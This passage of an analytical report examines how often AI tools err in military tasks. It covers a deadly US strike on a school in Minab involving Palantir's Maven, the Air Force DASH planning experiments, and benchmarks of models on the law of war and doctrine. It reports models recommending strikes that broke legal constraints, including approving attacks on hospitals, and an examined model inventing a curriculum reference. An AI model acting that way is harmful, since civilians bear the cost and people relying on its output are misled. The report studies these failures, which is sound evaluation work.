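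AI was part of the process, though its exact role is unclear. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists reliance on Maven as one of several factors in an unreleased Pentagon review, including outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

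Reliance on Maven seems to have weakened the checking. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to 凤凰网. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. This resembles automation bias, although the staff trusted the absence of a warning rather than a false output.

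Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. When skilled checkers are scarce, fewer errors are caught, whatever software they use.

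A hallucination rate probably would not have helped anyone foresee this strike. None of these accounts identifies a false statement that a language model wrote about the school. If a model did repeat the database's description of the building, its output was faithful to the record but wrong, and graders who used that database as their reference would have marked it correct. The rate also doesn't count a warning that never reached the target database or a decision to skip vetting, so halving it would not have fixed either problem.

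The official findings could change this account. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, so the public does not know whether Claude or another part of Maven proposed the school as a target, what the system displayed about it, or whether anyone at Central Command requested the optional vetting.

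## Error rates measured on military tasks

An investigation like the Pentagon's into the Minab strike can explain one failure, but measuring how often similar failures occur requires grading a system on many tasks. The US Air Force has done this for battle planning, and several research groups have tested language models on military law, doctrine and decisions. Most of these tests measured wrong answers or unworkable plans rather than hallucinations, so their results are not directly comparable with the legal and medical rates.

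### Choosing weapons in DASH-2

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software teams quickly build planning tools, and the Air Force compares the tools' results with those of military crews on simulated problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that after the first round, in summer 2025, the Air Force claimed AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

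In the second round, DASH-2, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon system for an identified target. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that one algorithm produced a course of action in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Breaking Defense reports that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, which makes the tools about 400 times faster per plan.

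Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, described the errors as subtle, not blatant, and gave the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for cloudy weather. A reviewer who checked only that the aircraft could carry the weapon and reach the target would have missed this error.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's but gives no accuracy rate for the people. A single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so more than two thirds of its invalid recommendations had the same cause.

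Errors with a common cause are easy to fix once somebody finds the cause, but they also make a large sample less informative. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. A tool that ignores cloud could make the same mistake in every solution for a cloudy target, so 6,000 solutions may be little more informative about reliability than 20 independent trials. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would also take 100 hours.

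It is unclear whether any of these errors were hallucinations. The Air Force does not say in its accounts which tools used language models, and other kinds of software can choose an unsuitable weapon without generating false text.

### People and tools in DASH-3

The third round, in September 2025, covered a wider range of problems. American, Canadian and British personnel and tools from six companies had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft after damage to their home base, investigate an unusual electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, who typically took about 19 minutes.

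Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had one hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure.

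The crews also lacked their usual data, because real planning networks are classified and the experiment used unclassified approximations. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best tools did not.

The company behind the 97% tool prepared the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. A headquarters that wanted similar results would probably have to do the same with new reporting every day.

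The 48% therefore describes people working on unfamiliar problems, and experienced joint planners would probably do better. The 97% is also probably too high, because the Air Force published the result for only the best of the six tools. If all six actually produced valid plans 90% of the time, and the organisers graded 30 plans from each, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better by luck. The average across all six tools would be a fairer comparison with the average person.

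DASH-3 also did not fully test whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If a tool got each step right 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of finished plans would be free of error. Later steps might catch some earlier mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

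### No hallucinations observed

Ohlund also said his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH-3, but even the best tool produced some plans that were not viable or tactically valid. Those plans would be hallucinations under Henley's definition, which covers incorrect or irrelevant outputs. The organisers must have meant something narrower, perhaps invented units or weapons.

Henley reports that the organisers monitored the outputs but does not say how many they checked or how. If the organisers found no hallucinations in 20 independent plans, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15% on the hallucination rate, and the limit would be higher if they had missed some.

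The 97% figure has no published sample size either. It could come from as few as 29 plans with one invalid, and the true share of invalid plans could then plausibly be as high as 18%. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. An 80% solution could still count as viable, depending on the graders' standard.

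Coverage of the 2026 experiments has concentrated on speed and how well the services work together. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-up that combined several tools. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event in which a member of the Space Force led the operational crew. The organisers collected data on workload and tested a quicker way to buy software.

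### Tests of military knowledge

Other researchers have tested language models directly, mostly with questions about doctrine, the official guidance on how forces organise and fight. Park, In and colleagues (*SALUTE*, 2026) built SALUTE-Bench from American doctrine, government documents and ten years of official defence news. It has 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended ones. Language models wrote the questions and answers from the source texts, and GPT-5 removed those it classified as invalid. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 questions and found them all acceptable.

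*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' knowledge of three American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement (when and how troops may use force) and military ethics. Language models drafted 519 multiple-choice questions with three options each, and people checked them against the texts. The models under test answered without seeing the source passage.

| Benchmark | Models | Wrong answers |
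|---|---|---|
| SALUTE-Bench (four options) | GPT-5 | 7.8% |
| | Qwen3-30B | 21.9% |
| | six general models with about 8 billion parameters | 22–37% |
| ARMOR 2025 (three options) | best of 20: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | 4.6% |
| | worst of 20: Mistral 7B | 18.9% |

GPT-5's result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the model had already discarded questions whose answer key it judged wrong and so was less likely to disagree with the key on the rest. It also did less well when it had to write its own answers, which another language model scored at an average of 73 out of 100 for correctness. That score rates the quality of the answers, so it does not mean that 27% of them were wrong.

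A third set of tests is larger but less informative for outsiders. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes 180 questions on infantry and other combat roles, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions from scratch, and three US Army officers vetted the other three sets. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells a military model. They keep the questions secret for national security reasons and publish error rates only relative to GPT-5's.

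EdgeRunner's model made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on the combat medic questions at the medium reasoning setting. Its error rate would be about 2.6% if GPT-5 was wrong on 2% of the questions, or about 26% if GPT-5 was wrong on 20%. A commander could use the comparison to choose between the two models, but not to decide whether either is safe enough for medics. Park and colleagues list another test of military knowledge, JointStaffBench, but report no scores from it.

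### Answer keys from manuals

These benchmarks mostly test the knowledge that is easiest to check, because the right answers are in a manual. Most of this material is also public, so models may have seen it many times in training. The answer to a question about where an enemy battalion is tonight would not be in a manual or in the training data.

SALUTE-Bench's questions on defence news are a partial exception, since they cover recent events and ask for some analysis. But the reference answers came from official news and press releases. If a government announces that it has sent a ship on a routine visit, a model that repeats this explanation would match the reference answer, but an intelligence analyst may need to know whether the explanation is true.

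Multiple-choice questions give a model little opportunity to fabricate, because it only has to pick an option. Johns and colleagues mention that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, but an accuracy score does not count such inventions. The options can also reveal the answer. In one sample question about an attack that would kill 15 civilians, one wrong option says that any attack that harms civilians is banned, and the other says that such attacks are allowed without restriction. A reader who knew no law could guess that the moderate option was right.

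Johns and colleagues accept that a strong score on their test shows competence at "structured constrained judgments", not readiness for autonomous use. The test excludes deception, uncertain sensors and planning over many steps.

### Decisions in historical battles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each, which is harder than recognising a rule. Military law experts wrote checklists for grading the answers. Three language models used these checklists to decide, by majority vote, whether each recommendation respected the laws of war.

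| Model | Recommendations that broke a legal constraint | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.4% | 5.1% |
| Three small models (3 to 4 billion parameters) | 61.5–69.0% | 0.7–1.5% |

The violation rates measure how often a model broke a legal constraint when one applied. They are not hallucination rates, but the two kinds of error can overlap. Li and colleagues found that most violations occurred because the model failed to notice a constraint. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places.

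The gap in error rates between WARBENCH and ARMOR 2025 is widest for small models. Llama 3 8B chose the wrong option on 11.3% of ARMOR's questions, whereas Llama 3.2 3B broke 69% of the applicable constraints in WARBENCH. Llama 3.2 3B is the smaller model, which explains some of the difference. But multiple-choice questions also indicate that a rule is at stake, while in a battle scenario the model has to identify the facts that make a rule apply, such as the presence of a hospital.

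Compression made the small models worse. Storing Llama 3.2 3B's parameters at four bits each instead of 16 raised its violation rate from 69.0% to 92.5%. This matters to a force that wants to run a model on a laptop in the field.

One weakness of the grading is that the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. In a check against human experts on 27 scenarios, each judge agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 decisions were unlawful and that Opus 4.6 missed two of those. A majority vote may do better than a single judge, but if the panel also tends to miss violations, the true rates are higher than those in the table.

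Li and colleagues also tested how incomplete or contradictory intelligence affects models' plans. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information and 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing. Its score fell to 0.48 when conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40% of the information.

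The conflicting reports therefore harmed performance more than three times as much as the gaps did. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. Li and colleagues did not test officers on the same scenarios, so these scores do not show whether a human staff would cope better. Officers might also do badly when 40% of the details have been replaced.

### An oral examination

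In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four models the oral examination that the college gives its senior officers. Panels of faculty members asked follow-up questions, so the models had to do more than recognise a correct option. All four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B+.

Answers that received passing grades still contained factual errors. ChatGPT described an outdated Pentagon process for developing new capabilities as current, and made up a reference to the college's curriculum, which it had not been given. Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint force's warfighting concept. The examiners recognised these mistakes because they knew the subject. They did not count how many statements each model made, so the examination provides no hallucination rate. All eight examiners knew they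 were grading AI.

### Intelligence work

The most relevant review for intelligence summaries is *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026). It covers 74 studies related to open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially available information. More than 20 of them mention hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in an open-source intelligence system. That system used retrieval and had a hallucination rate of 4%, under conditions that the reviewers call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

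The review also shows how much a test's format can matter. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. Another study had models follow an analyst's workflow of sorting incoming material, searching further and drafting a report. None met analysts' standards for report quality or for describing complex attackers. A planner who saw only the first result might conclude that the model could replace the analysts.

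None of the military tests described here produced an error rate for summarising classified reporting or for assembling target files. Such rates may exist elsewhere, since Palmieri and colleagues reviewed only open-source work and armed forces may keep their results secret. Boyce and colleagues note that the testing company Scale AI began working with the Pentagon on classified applications in 2024.

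### Comparison with law and medicine

In law and medicine, models have usually made fewer errors when working from a curated record than when answering open questions from memory. DASH-3 fits this pattern because its best tool had a short, complete briefing in a format it could read. The 4% error rate for the open-source intelligence system also fits, but a single system is weak evidence.

DASH-2 fits less well, because 30% of one tool's recommendations were invalid even though the problems also came with a given set of targets, aircraft and weapons. A plan has to combine range, weather, fuel and timing, and overlooking one of these can ruin it, whereas a summary can copy facts from its source one at a time. Treatment advice, the closer medical counterpart to planning, had hallucination rates of about 3% to 34% in the studies of cancer and stroke.

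Giving a model source documents does not guarantee a low error rate in civilian work either. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents contained a hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages in the documents. NotebookLM gave only 15 answers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* found that unmodified models were right only 48% to 54% of the time when they sorted claims about technical policy reports into six categories of truthfulness.

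The best models in ARMOR 2025 answered from memory and were wrong less than 5% of the time, which seems to contradict the pattern. They probably did well because the laws of war are public and widely discussed, like the famous Supreme Court cases on which models did best. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately models would answer questions about an obscure foreign regiment.

WARBENCH's results with conflicting reports agree with the medical studies in which models accepted a planted false detail. Comparisons of models with people are less consistent between medicine and military planning. GPT-4 and doctors made about the same number of mistakes in summaries of patient records, but in DASH-3 people produced invalid plans 52% of the time, while the best tool did so 3% of the time. Much of that gap may be due to the unfamiliar problems and the time pressure.

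Overall, the military results fit the cautious position on civilian rates, which uses them to rank tasks by risk and not to predict a percentage. The evidence is uneven across the five military uses:

| Military use | Closest military or intelligence measurement |
|---|---|
| Summarising reporting | none in these tests |
| Answering questions over holdings | 4% hallucination rate for one open-source system |
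| Drafting intelligence reports | no model met analysts' standards in a cybersecurity test, but no hallucination rate |
| Assembling target files | none in these tests |
| Proposing courses of action | 30% invalid for one tool in DASH-2, 3% for the best tool in DASH-3, 8–69% legal violations in WARBENCH |

The Chinese ship report began with a question over holdings and continued with a drafted intelligence report. The error therefore did not involve proposing courses of action, which is the best-measured use. The DASH-2 problems also started with an already identified target, so a tool could have scored 100% by choosing a suitable weapon for every target, even if one of the buildings on the list was a school.
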